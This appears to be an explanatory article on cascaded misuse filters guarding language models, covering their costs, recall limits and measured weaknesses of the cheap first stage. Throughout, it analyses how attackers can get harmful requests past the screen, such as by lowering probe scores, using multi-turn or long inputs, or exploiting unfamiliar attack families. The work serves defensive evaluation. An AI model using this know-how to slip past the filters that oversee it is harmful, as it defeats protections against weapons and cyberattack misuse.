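# Attacks on the cheap first stage of cascaded misuse filters

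## What is a cascaded misuse filter, and why does a cheap screen come first?

A misuse filter is a classifier that checks a language model's traffic for harmful requests or answers. It works separately from the model's own refusals. Developers can't rely on refusals alone because jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, still defeat them too often. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have built misuse filters, mainly to prevent help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The guarded model is the model whose traffic the filter screens, and an exchange is a prompt together with its answer.

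Good filters are expensive because the best classifiers for the job are themselves language models. A monitor about as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of serving that model, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku still adds about 25%, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025).

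A cascaded misuse filter uses two classifiers. A cheap first stage scores all traffic, lets through whatever scores as harmless, and escalates only the rest to an expensive second stage. This saves most of the cost of running the expensive classifier on everything. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that if an attacker can make the weaker first stage confident that a prompt is harmless, the stronger second stage never examines it.

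### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier gives each input a score, such as an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1, and a threshold is used to turn that score into a decision. In a cascade, exchanges that score above the first stage's threshold, called the escalation threshold, go to the second stage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 exchanges arrive and 100 of them are harmful.

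| | First stage escalates | First stage passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |

The 9,990 harmless exchanges the first stage escalates are its false positives, and the 10 harmful ones it passes are its false negatives. Recall is the share of harmful cases a classifier catches, so first-stage recall here is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Lowering the threshold would raise recall but also escalate more harmless traffic.

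Fewer than 1% of the escalated exchanges in this example are harmful. The same classifier would be useless as a stand-alone filter because it would refuse one harmless user in ten. A weak, cheap model can serve as the first stage of a cascade because the exchanges it wrongly flags only go on to a second check, but the harmful exchanges it misses are not checked again.

Harmful exchanges are also so rare that nearly all of the second stage's cost comes from examining harmless traffic. The benign budget is the share of harmless traffic that the developer can afford to have the second stage examine, which is 10% in the table.

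The idea is older than language models. Kramár and colleagues trace it to Paul Viola and Michael Jones, whose 2001 face detector checked many small windows of a photograph, almost none of which contained a face. Simple tests ruled out most windows immediately, and the detector ran its heavier computation only on the rest. Misuse filters face an equally lopsided problem, since almost none of the requests they check are misuse. Unlike the face detector, though, they also face people who deliberately write requests so that the first test will dismiss them as harmless.

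### The cost of a cascade

Write c₁ for the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, c₂ for the cost of running the second, and e for the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. The average cost per exchange is then

c₁ + e·c₂

Running the second stage on everything would cost c₂, so the cascade saves money whenever c₁ is smaller than (1 − e)·c₂.

The formula can be checked against figures Anthropic has published. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes a two-stage system that guarded Claude Opus 4. Both stages were exchange classifiers, which judge an answer together with the prompt that produced it. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting c₂ to 1 gives a total of 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of that total, which matches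 the share the paper reports.

On these figures, the cascade uses 43% of the compute that running the second stage on all traffic would take. The paper's headline saving is larger, a factor of 5.4 over Anthropic's earlier single exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage classifier alone accounts for a factor of 3, so the cascade contributed the smaller part of the improvement.

Because the first stage accounts for 77% of the spending, halving the escalation rate e would cut the total by only about 12%. A first stage that cost nothing would cut it by 77%, and a linear probe comes close to that. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model,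 takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. One pass through the separate and much smaller Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion per token.

When c₁ is close to zero, the formula is approximately e·c₂. Anthropic's production system uses a probe as its first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so its compute should be about 0.055, or an eighth of 0.433. The paper reports a roughly eightfold reduction. It sets the compute of Anthropic's previous generation of filters at 100. On that scale, the single exchange classifier uses 150, the first cascade 27.8 and the production system 3.5.

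Because the production system's first stage uses less compute, extra escalation raises its total compute by a larger proportion. Doubling e would have raised the first cascade's compute by 23%, but it would double the production system's. The production system's new total would be about 7 on the same scale, still a quarter of what the first cascade used.

Besides saving compute, a cheap first screen can sometimes improve performance. In their 2025 tests, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found settings in which a two-stage filter did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They attributed this to the two classifiers making different mistakes, so that with a low enough threshold, the first stage removed many more would-be false positives than true positives. They added that a gain on a fixed test set may not hold when attackers target the first stage.

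### Anthropic: a probe that still counts after escalation

The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026 guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model writes its answer, the probe produces a score at each token, and the system keeps a moving average of these scores, so that one odd token does not trigger an escalation. When the score exceeds the escalation threshold, the exchange goes to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained as an exchange classifier. The system then combines both results:

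final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Both terms are logits, or logarithms of the odds of harm. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 3 means a probability of about 95%. So if the probe gives 0 and the classifier gives 3, the final score is 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, or about 79%. The probe takes less compute than the classifier but carries slightly more than half the weight, even in cases the classifier has examined. This weighting makes some sense because, on Anthropic's collection of jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so the probe and the classifier could each correct some of the other's errors.

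The probe can pass an exchange by itself. It cannot block one by itself, because every block follows from the combined score.

Anthropic measured the system in a shadow deployment, a trial run on real traffic, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged. Anthropic also engaged human red-teamers to attack the filter at length.

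### Google DeepMind: sending on only the uncertain middle

A first stage can also use two thresholds to sort traffic into harmless, harmful and uncertain. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggested this in 2025 as an improvement on their design. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported building and testing such a cascade for cyberattack requests.

Their probe reads activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while that model processes the prompt, and does not use the answer. If the probe's score falls below the lower threshold, the cascade classifies the prompt as harmless. If the score is above the upper threshold, the cascade classifies the prompt as an attack with no further check. If it falls between the two, the cascade sends the prompt to a language model with written instructions for spotting attacks, and that model's verdict replaces the probe's.

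A cascade is meant to give good accuracy at low cost. The researchers compare settings by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a different setting, because with a nearly free probe, escalating 8% of prompts costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and a fiftieth corresponds to escalating about 2%.

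Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has put into user-facing versions of Gemini. The cascade figures come from test data, so they are evidence of what the design can do but don't describe Gemini's live filter.

### OpenAI: first the subject, then the harm

OpenAI's first stage has the easier task of detecting whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject, which in 2025 was biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced ChatGPT agent, a product that browses and carries out tasks, in July of that year. VentureBeat reported that classifiers scanned all of the product's traffic. The topical classifier had a recall of 96% for biology-related content, and the reasoning monitor had a recall of 84% for content about weaponization. The 96% figure measures how well the classifier recognises a subject, not harm, so it is not comparable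 with the recall of Anthropic's probe.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes the current form of the system, which scans the messages in all conversations and covers two areas. One area is biology and chemistry, and the other is cybersecurity. The first stage now consists of several topical classifiers. Some read the guarded model's activations, and another is an updated version of the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. The first stage can only pass content or escalate it to the second stage, and it escalates if any one classifier flags the content. The second stage is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to classify answers using a list of threats, and it blocks those in a high-risk category.

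A first stage that screens by subject sends even a biology student's innocent question to the second stage, so e depends on how much of the traffic concerns biology or security, not on how suspicious it looks. The benefit is that an attacker who disguises only a harmful purpose still reaches the reasoning model, because the subject remains visible. The card's account of the monitor gives neither an escalation share nor a cost, so outsiders can't do the calculation that Anthropic's figures allow.

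In higher-risk uses, another mechanism runs while the model generates its answer. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July 2026 and kept it for Astra. Classifiers monitor the model's activations. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it. The cheap classifier can therefore delay an answer on its own, but it cannot refuse one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists trained refusals before all these filters and offline detection after them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer cards, including one for GPT-6.1 Terra, so details may have changed since September.

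### What the first stage reads

The designs differ in what they give the cheap classifier to work with.

| System and date | First stage reads | Share escalated | Verdict it can give alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first cascade (January 2026) | Text of prompt and answer | About 10% | Pass |
| Anthropic, production (January 2026) | Activations while the model writes its answer | About 5.5% | Pass |
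| Google DeepMind, tested cascade (January 2026) | Activations on the prompt only | About 8% in the setting above | Pass or flag as an attack |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Messages in the conversation, partly through activations | No figure in the card's account of the monitor | Pass |

A first stage that reads only the prompt can act before the guarded model has written anything. Prompts also make up most of the text that a filter has to process, which is one reason Cunningham, Peng and colleagues concentrated on them. But some prompts look harmless until the answer shows what they were for. A filter that reads only the answer can also miss misuse, because the answer may look harmless without the prompt that gives it its meaning. Anthropic therefore moved to exchange classifiers, which read the prompt and answer together. Its filter has to rescore the exchange as the answer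 grows, and the user may already have received part of the answer by the time the score crosses the threshold.

Using a model's activations allows either kind of reading with little compute, but it ties the filter to that model. A probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A text classifier can be used with different guarded models unchanged.

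## Is a cascade only as robust as its first stage?

A cascade can't block a harmful exchange that its first stage passes, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the first stage's. In ordinary use, first-stage recall may be so high that the second stage causes most of the misses. The limit matters far more when attackers can lower first-stage recall without also fooling the second stage.

### Recall when both stages must flag

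Take a cascade that blocks an exchange only when both stages flag it. For the first stage, flagging means escalating. Let r₁ be first-stage recall, and let r₂ be the share of all harmful exchanges that the second stage would flag if it examined every one of them. The recall of the cascade is then

R = P(both stages flag), given that the exchange is harmful

Any exchange that both stages flag is among those the first stage flags and among those the second would flag. R therefore can't exceed r₁ or r₂. The lower limit comes from counting misses. The first stage misses a share 1 − r₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second misses a share 1 − r₂. The cascade loses the most when no exchange belongs to both groups, and it then loses (1 − r₁) + (1 − r₂). Subtracting that from 1 leaves r₁ + r₂ − 1, so

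r₁ + r₂ − 1 ≤ R ≤ min(r₁, r₂)

Suppose r₁ is 0.98 and r₂ is 0.95. Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the first stage misses 20, and the second would miss 50 if it saw them all. If the second stage would miss all 20 that the first stage misses, the cascade misses 50 and R is 0.95. If the two groups of misses don't overlap, the cascade misses 70 and R is 0.93. If the errors are independent, so that the second stage is equally likely to miss an exchange whether or not the first stage flagged it, R is 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931.

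All three answers are within two percentage points of each other. When both stages are good, the relation between their errors hardly matters, and the stage with the lower recall accounts for most of the loss. Here the second stage has the lower recall, although it is the better classifier, because its threshold has to be much stricter.

The product rule needs no assumption of independence if the developer measures the second stage's recall only on harmful exchanges that the first stage escalated. R is then exactly r₁ times that recall. Multiplying r₁ by a recall measured on all harmful exchanges gives only an approximation.

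Now suppose an attacker finds a kind of request that cuts r₁ to 0.5. Then R can't exceed 0.5, however good the second stage is. With r₂ still at 0.95, R lies between 0.45 and 0.5, so replacing the second stage with a perfect classifier would raise R by at most 0.05.

A developer who has measured r₁ at 0.98 may still be exposed to this, because recall is an average over the attacks in the test set. If the test set contains ten equally common families of attack, a first stage that catches every attack from nine of them and 80% of those from the tenth has a recall of 0.98. Its recall is 0.80 against an attacker who uses only the tenth family.

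Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured a drop of this kind. Their filter, GuardChain, checks each prompt against fixed text patterns and then with a lightweight classifier that runs on ordinary processors. It passes the prompt to a small neural network only if the classifier is unsure. The researchers tested it on attacks from five public collections that they had left out of training. The classifier confidently labeled 72% of these attacks benign, so the neural network never examined them. That would cap recall at 28%.

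The cap probably doesn't apply to every version of GuardChain, because the paper also reports an F1 score of 0.573 for the whole pipeline on these attacks. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a score of 0.573 requires recall of at least 40%. At 40% recall, most of the attacks would still get through, and nobody in this test adapted them to the first-stage classifier.

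### When different mistakes help

Medical researchers have studied the same arithmetic for diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* distinguishes an AND rule, under which a patient counts as ill only if both tests are positive, from an OR rule, under which one positive test is enough. A misuse filter that flags an exchange only if both stages flag it uses the AND rule, also called testing in series. A filter that lets either stage block an exchange uses the OR rule, or testing in parallel.

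*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas for both. In the notation used here they are

recall in series = r₁r₂ + c

recall in parallel = 1 − [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + c]

The term c is the covariance of the two stages' results on harmful exchanges. It is positive when the stages tend to catch and miss the same exchanges, zero when their errors are independent, and negative when one tends to catch what the other misses. It raises recall in series by as much as it lowers recall in parallel. The results for 1,000 harmful exchanges with the recalls above are as follows.

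| Overlap between the stages' misses | Blocked if both must flag | Blocked if either may block |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 950 | 980 |
| Independent errors | 931 | 999 |
| None | 930 | 1,000 |

When the stages run in series, the second stage can't catch the first stage's misses because it never sees them. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. In the top row of the table, the second stage flags 950 of the 980 escalated exchanges (96.9%) but would flag none of the 20 that the first stage passed. In the bottom row, it flags 930 of the 980 (94.9%) but would flag all 20 that the first stage passed.

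Independence is often assumed for convenience rather than measured. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that the assumption simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers don't usually report how the results of different tests depend on each other. Its example is a pair of coronavirus tests. One detects the virus itself, and the other detects antibodies, which can take weeks to appear, by which time the virus may be gone. Each test therefore tends to be positive when the other is negative. Two misuse classifiers can be related in the same way if one is weak against a kind of attack that the other handles well, and their covariance will change with the mix of attacks.

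The OR rule increases false alarms, so a developer can let the first stage block only at a much higher threshold than the one it uses for escalation. Google DeepMind's tested cascade does this with its upper threshold, and the medical review calls the equivalent rule "believe the extreme". An attack that scores below the lower threshold still passes without a second check, so the first stage still limits what the cascade can catch.

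Averaging two classifiers' scores is another way to benefit from their different mistakes, because the average depends on how far each score is from the threshold. Suppose each classifier flags exchanges with a logit above 0. One harmful exchange gets −1 from the first classifier and +3 from the second, and another gets +3 and −1. A rule that requires both flags catches neither exchange, but averaging catches both because each has an average of +1. Anthropic's weighted score can benefit this way only on exchanges that the probe has already escalated.

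### Why a loose gate can be hard to evade

The bounds treat r₁ and r₂ as fixed, but each depends on a threshold, and a gate's threshold can be far looser than a stand-alone filter's. Anthropic's production probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues test a classifier on its own, they set its threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A gate can therefore flag roughly 55 times as much traffic as a filter that refuses users directly.

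Loosening a classifier's threshold never lowers its recall. A weak classifier used as a gate can be harder to evade than a strong classifier used alone, if the gate's threshold is loose enough by comparison. This is the main objection to the idea that a cascade inherits the weakness of its cheap classifier.

A weak classifier used as a gate can be harder to evade than a strong classifier used alone, as in this simple model with invented numbers. Suppose each classifier's scores on harmless traffic follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On harmful requests the curve has the same width, but its mean is 3 for the weak classifier and 4 for the strong one. A filter that may refuse 0.1% of harmless traffic needs a threshold of 3.09, and a gate that may escalate 5.5% of it needs a threshold of 1.60. The strong classifier used alone then catches 82% of harmful requests,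 while the weak classifier used as a gate escalates 92%. To get half their requests past the classifier, attackers would have to lower their average score by 0.91 for the strong filter and by 1.40 for the weak gate.

Getting past either stage is enough to defeat the cascade, so its recall is lower than the gate's. If the second stage keeps its threshold of 3.09 and the classifiers' errors are independent, the cascade catches 0.92 × 0.82, or about 75%, which is worse than the strong classifier alone. But the gate has already removed most of the harmless traffic, so the second stage can flag 1.8% of the harmless exchanges it receives while the system refuses only 0.1% of all harmless traffic. Its threshold can therefore be lowered to 2.09, which raises its recall to 97% and the cascade's to 89%.

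| Filter | Harmful requests caught, no attack | Attack lowers both scores by 1 | Attack lowers only the weak score by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier alone | 82% | 46% | 82% |
| Weak classifier alone | 46% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Cascade, strict second stage | 75% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Cascade, relaxed second stage | 89% | 54% | 5.3% |

With the relaxed second stage, the cascade beats its own strongest classifier without refusing more harmless users, even under an attack that affects both classifiers equally. This fits the 2025 finding by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues that a two-stage filter can slightly outperform its strongest classifier. The real gain is probably smaller than in the model, because two classifiers that look for the same harms will often raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges, which would leave less room to relax the second stage's threshold.

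The objection fails in the last column, where an attack lowers the weak classifier's scores by 3 and harmful requests get the same scores as ordinary traffic. The gate then escalates only 5.5% of them, the same rate as for ordinary traffic, so the strong classifier examines very few of the harmful requests, though it would have caught 82% of them. An attack that lowered the scores further would bring the escalation rate below 5.5%.

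Medical programmes make the same trade-off without this problem. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how HIV screening typically starts with a highly sensitive test and confirms the positives with a highly specific one, which can be slower and more expensive because fewer people need it. Patients rarely have a reason to make the first test come out negative, but people attacking a misuse filter do, so a loose threshold protects the filter only to the extent that the first-stage classifier's score is hard to lower.

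Cunningham and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. They set the first-stage threshold of their first cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming collections. They also tested a probe by itself on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. Even at a refusal rate of 0.1%, only about 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past the probe. A threshold that flagged more exchanges could only have reduced that share. But the collection was fixed, so nobody could revise an attack after seeing the probe's score. The test therefore can't rule out an attack like the one in the last column.

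### A low first score can outlast escalation

In the simplest cascade, an attacker who fails to get past the first stage gains nothing, because the second stage judges the exchange from scratch. In Anthropic's production system, such an attacker can still benefit from lowering the probe's score, because it makes up 55% of the final score after escalation.

Suppose an exchange reaches the second stage with a probe logit of −4, which corresponds to a 1.8% probability of harm. The classifier gives it +3, or about 95%. The final score is

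0.55 × (−4) + 0.45 × 3 = −2.20 + 1.35 = −0.85

If the system blocks scores above 0, it allows the exchange, even though the more compute-intensive classifier rated it very probably harmful. The classifier would need a logit above 4.89, or a probability of about 99.3%, to outweigh the probe. In general, the classifier's logit has to rise by 1.22 points to offset each point that an attacker takes off the probe's logit.

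Both thresholds in this example are assumptions, because Anthropic has published neither. With a blocking threshold of −1, the system would stop the exchange. With an escalation threshold above −4, the exchange would reach the classifier only by some other route, such as random escalation. The formula would then still include the exchange's low probe score, unless the developer used a different formula for such exchanges.

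The weighting can also help the filter. If the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = +0.75, and the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed. R can therefore exceed r₂ in such a cascade. It still can't exceed r₁, because an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate never gets a combined score. An attacker who lowers the probe's score reduces both the number of exchanges escalated and the final score of those that are.

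### Why guarantees for single models don't carry over

Proving that each classifier resists small changes to its input may not solve these problems, because research on image classifiers shows that such proofs don't automatically extend to a cascade. A robustness certificate guarantees that changing an image by less than a certain amount won't alter a classifier's answer. A certification method is sound if it never issues a false guarantee.

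Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, put several certifiable networks in sequence, training each later network only on images that the earlier ones couldn't certify. The cascade gives the answer of the first network that can certify its own, or the last network's answer if none can. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the cascade appeared to cut the error rate that an attacker could cause from 46.1% to 36.4%. The calculation treated the cascade's answer as certified whenever the network that supplied it had a certificate.

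Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that this inference is invalid. Their counterexample needs only two networks and two nearly identical images:

- On the original image, the first network can't certify its answer. The second certifies the answer "cat", so the cascade says "cat" and treats the answer as certified.
- On the slightly altered image, the first network certifies the answer "dog". The cascade says "dog" and never consults the second network.

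Both networks' certificates are correct. The second network would still answer "cat" on the altered image, as its certificate guarantees, and the first certified nothing about the original. The small change altered which network decided, and no certificate covers that switch.

Mangal and colleagues then attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained. One cascade for recognising handwritten digits had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%, but under attack it classified only 11.17% of images correctly. The best single network in that cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54%, so using it alone would have been far safer.

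That case was among the worst. The paper says that cascades under attack were "almost always" less accurate than the certified accuracy of their best single network, but in its results this is true of only 7 of the 15 cascades tested. Those seven were all digit classifiers. The seven CIFAR-10 cascades stayed above their best network's certified accuracy, although the attack found false certificates in every one. A stronger attack might have done more damage.

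The researchers also describe a safe way to combine the networks, in which all of them vote on every image. The combination certifies its answer only if the certified votes for it would still win if every uncertified network voted for the runner-up. No network decides alone, so an attacker can't take one out of the decision. In a constructed example, three networks that are each certified and correct on half the images reach 75% together. The researchers found such gains hard to get on realistic data. Voting also requires running every network on every input, which a misuse cascade is designed to avoid.

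Today's misuse filters have no certificates of this kind, and rewording a request differs from making a tiny change to an image. But the same logic applies. Evidence that the second stage resists an attack is evidence that the cascade does too only if the attack can't stop the exchange from reaching the second stage.

### Is a cascade weaker than its best model?

Sun, Chen and Li (2026) argue in *When Efficiency Backfires* that a cascade is generally more vulnerable than its strongest model. They study cascades that answer questions rather than filter misuse. A small language model answers first, a decision module checks whether the answer is good enough, and the system calls a larger model if it isn't.

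For two models, the argument starts from the questions on which the cascade stops early. On all the other questions the cascade gives the large model's answer, so the two systems make identical errors there. The whole difference is therefore

cascade's error − large model's error = P(stops early) × (small model's error − large model's error, on questions where the cascade stops early)

With more than two models, there is one such term for each stage before the last where the cascade can stop. Sun and colleagues assume that the final model is at least as accurate as the earlier model on every group of questions where the cascade stops early, and strictly more accurate on at least one group that occurs. Under this assumption, the cascade makes more errors than its final model. Attacks can widen the gap by making the cascade stop early more often, or by making it stop early on more of the questions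 that the small model handles especially badly.

The mathematics is correct, but the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Sun and colleagues call the assumption mild, yet it fails in one of their own test systems. Before any attack, that cascade answered 78% of questions correctly and its larger model alone answered 76%, so the small model must have been more accurate than the large one on the questions it answered itself. Across all the cascades tested, their attacks cut accuracy by up to 84.6%. They brought this one down to 21%, while its larger model alone still scored 63%.

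The formula applies to a misuse filter whose first stage can only pass or escalate an exchange, and whose second stage decides everything it receives. The assumption about accuracy holds almost by definition on harmful traffic. The first stage is wrong about every harmful exchange it passes, so the second stage can't do worse on those exchanges, and it does better if it would have flagged even one. The cascade's extra error is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage passes and the second would have flagged, which equals r₂ − R.

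The first stage is always right to pass a harmless exchange, and the second stage might have refused some of the exchanges it passes. At the same threshold, a cascade therefore misses at least as many harmful exchanges as its second stage would alone, but refuses no more harmless ones. In the bell-curve model, the relaxed second stage raised recall by giving up some of those avoided refusals.

With the recalls of 0.98 and 0.95 used earlier, r₂ − R is at most 0.02, and it is zero if the second stage would also miss every attack the first stage passes. When an attack cuts r₁ to 0.5 but leaves r₂ at 0.95, the difference is at least 0.45. A developer can measure this difference by running the second stage on known attacks that the first stage passed.

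## Why do cheap screens call some attacks confidently benign?

A loose escalation threshold catches harmful requests with uncertain first-stage scores. It does little against a confident miss, a harmful input that a classifier gives a very low probability of harm. Confident misses have four main causes. Developers can train a classifier only on attacks they already know. The first-stage classifier may read less of the traffic than the guarded model does, or may average its scores over a long input and so lose a short harmful part. And the step that converts raw scores into probabilities can turn a middling score on unfamiliar input into a very low probability of harm.

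### Training on known attacks

The most detailed measurements come from web security. A busy website can screen every request with a fast classifier and send only suspicious ones to a slower, more careful examiner, as a cascaded misuse filter does. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested how the fast classifier handles a kind of attack missing from its training data.

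The researchers took seven families of published web attacks and held out one family at a time for testing only. They used harmless requests and the other six families to train the classifiers, convert their scores into probabilities and choose every threshold. They placed each attack inside a real request recorded during ordinary browsing, so that attacks and harmless traffic shared the same sites, pages and field names. In the original benchmark, every attack came in the same template, so a classifier could separate attacks from harmless traffic perfectly by looking only at the template.

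The largest losses were on path traversal, an attack that tries to reach files outside the folders a website makes public. The table compares how the classifiers handled these attacks with and without path traversal examples in their training data. Each classifier could escalate 5% of harmless traffic.

| First-stage classifier | Escalated, traversal in training | Escalated, traversal held out |
|---|---|---|
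| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a somewhat larger model trained on the same task | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| N-gram model, which weighs short strings of characters | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The n-gram model escalated held-out traversal less often than it escalated harmless requests.

ModernBERT's result also depended on chance in training. Across ten training runs on the same data, it escalated between 50% and 81% of held-out traversal and gave between 37% and 60% of it a probability of harm below 0.05. These probabilities treat attacks and harmless requests as equally common, so a value below 0.05 means that the score is more than 19 times as typical of harmless traffic as of attacks. Every run escalated at least 98.4% of the attacks from known families, so testing only on those would not have revealed that some runs were much worse than others. Averaging the ten runs' probabilities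 still left 38% of held-out traversal below 0.05.

Results were better for other attack families. ModernBERT gave a probability below 0.05 to only 3% of held-out cross-site scripting attacks, which plant malicious code in web pages, and it escalated 98% of them. For Log4Shell, an attack on widely used logging software, the share of confident misses ranged from 12% to 51% over seven runs. A classifier can therefore generalise well to one new kind of attack and badly to another.

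Part of the reason is that a classifier learns whatever features separate the two groups in its training data, even if they aren't what makes an attack harmful. Several attack families encoded special characters in a way that is rare in ordinary browsing. When Kisielewicz and colleagues removed this encoding and retrained the n-gram model, the share of held-out cross-site scripting attacks it escalated fell from 88% to 15%. ModernBERT's results barely changed, so it had not relied on the encoding.

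ModernBERT had a similar weakness in another test. The researchers added attacks on software flaws from 2015 to 2024 to its training data, and it then escalated 99% of 423 attacks from 2025 and 2026. But when they replaced the harmful part of 62 of the attack requests with a legitimate value, ModernBERT still escalated 89% of the harmless versions. A control classifier without access to the values in a request escalated 93% of the recent attacks. Both classifiers had largely learned what requests from an automated attack tool look like, so they would have little basis for detecting a new attack that looked different.

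Models that the researchers hadn't trained on any of the attack families did much better. Jev and Clef are commercial models that answer a yes-or-no question about a text with a probability. Each escalated at least 97.6% of every family within the 5% benign budget. An open, handwritten rule set escalated at least 81% of every family. The comparison favours the commercial models, because the attacks are public and those models' undisclosed training data may well have included them.

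The ranking also depends on the harmless traffic. On an older collection from 2007, ModernBERT escalated at least 82.9% of every held-out attack family, while Jev escalated only 10% of one family. The researchers attribute this to the collection, because most of its attack families share a telltale pattern that helps a trained classifier, and its artificial harmless requests look suspicious to a model that judges content.

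### Length, turns and missing context

Google DeepMind's tests of probes for cyberattack requests show similar gaps in a misuse filter. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations. They also tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens and attacks that a language model had rewritten to be harder to recognise. The table gives the main results at a single threshold for each probe. The three Gemini models followed written instructions and gave a verdict directly.

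| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Existing jailbreaks missed | Red-teaming attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
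| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Probe selected for the cascade | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 0.2% | 14.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% | 19.67% |
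| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 13.11% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks, and the probe did better on long attacks and existing jailbreaks. But the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and red-teaming attacks as Gemini did. Those are the dangerous cases for a cascade that runs the probe first, because the second stage would have caught many of them.

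In the multi-turn attacks, the malicious purpose emerges only over several messages, and the probes' training data contained just 41 such conversations, compared with 1,928 short attacks. The training data included no red-teaming attacks. The researchers call these attacks adaptive, but in the final version the attacking model made one attempt at each and got no feedback from the filter. They had found that repeating a first attempt worked at least as well as revising it over several rounds. The 42.46% therefore does not measure what a persistent human attacker could achieve.

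It also isn't a count of confident misses, because some of the missed attacks would have landed in the uncertain middle and gone to Flash. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many scored below their cascade's lower threshold. The middle is narrow, though. An appendix puts it at about 3% of prompts, not the 8% given in the main text.

The miss rates also depend heavily on how much the developer minds false alarms. When the researchers chose thresholds that gave missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, the selected probe's false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, but its miss rate on the red-teaming attacks rose from 42.46% to 69.61%.

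A classifier can also miss an attack because it never reads the harmful part. ModernBERT read at most 512 tokens of a web request. It escalated 93% of a sample of held-out attacks, but 43% when the same attacks came late in long requests. The rule set's 2021 release blocked every Log4Shell attack in the fields that the relevant rule covers, but only 2% of the same attacks elsewhere in the request.

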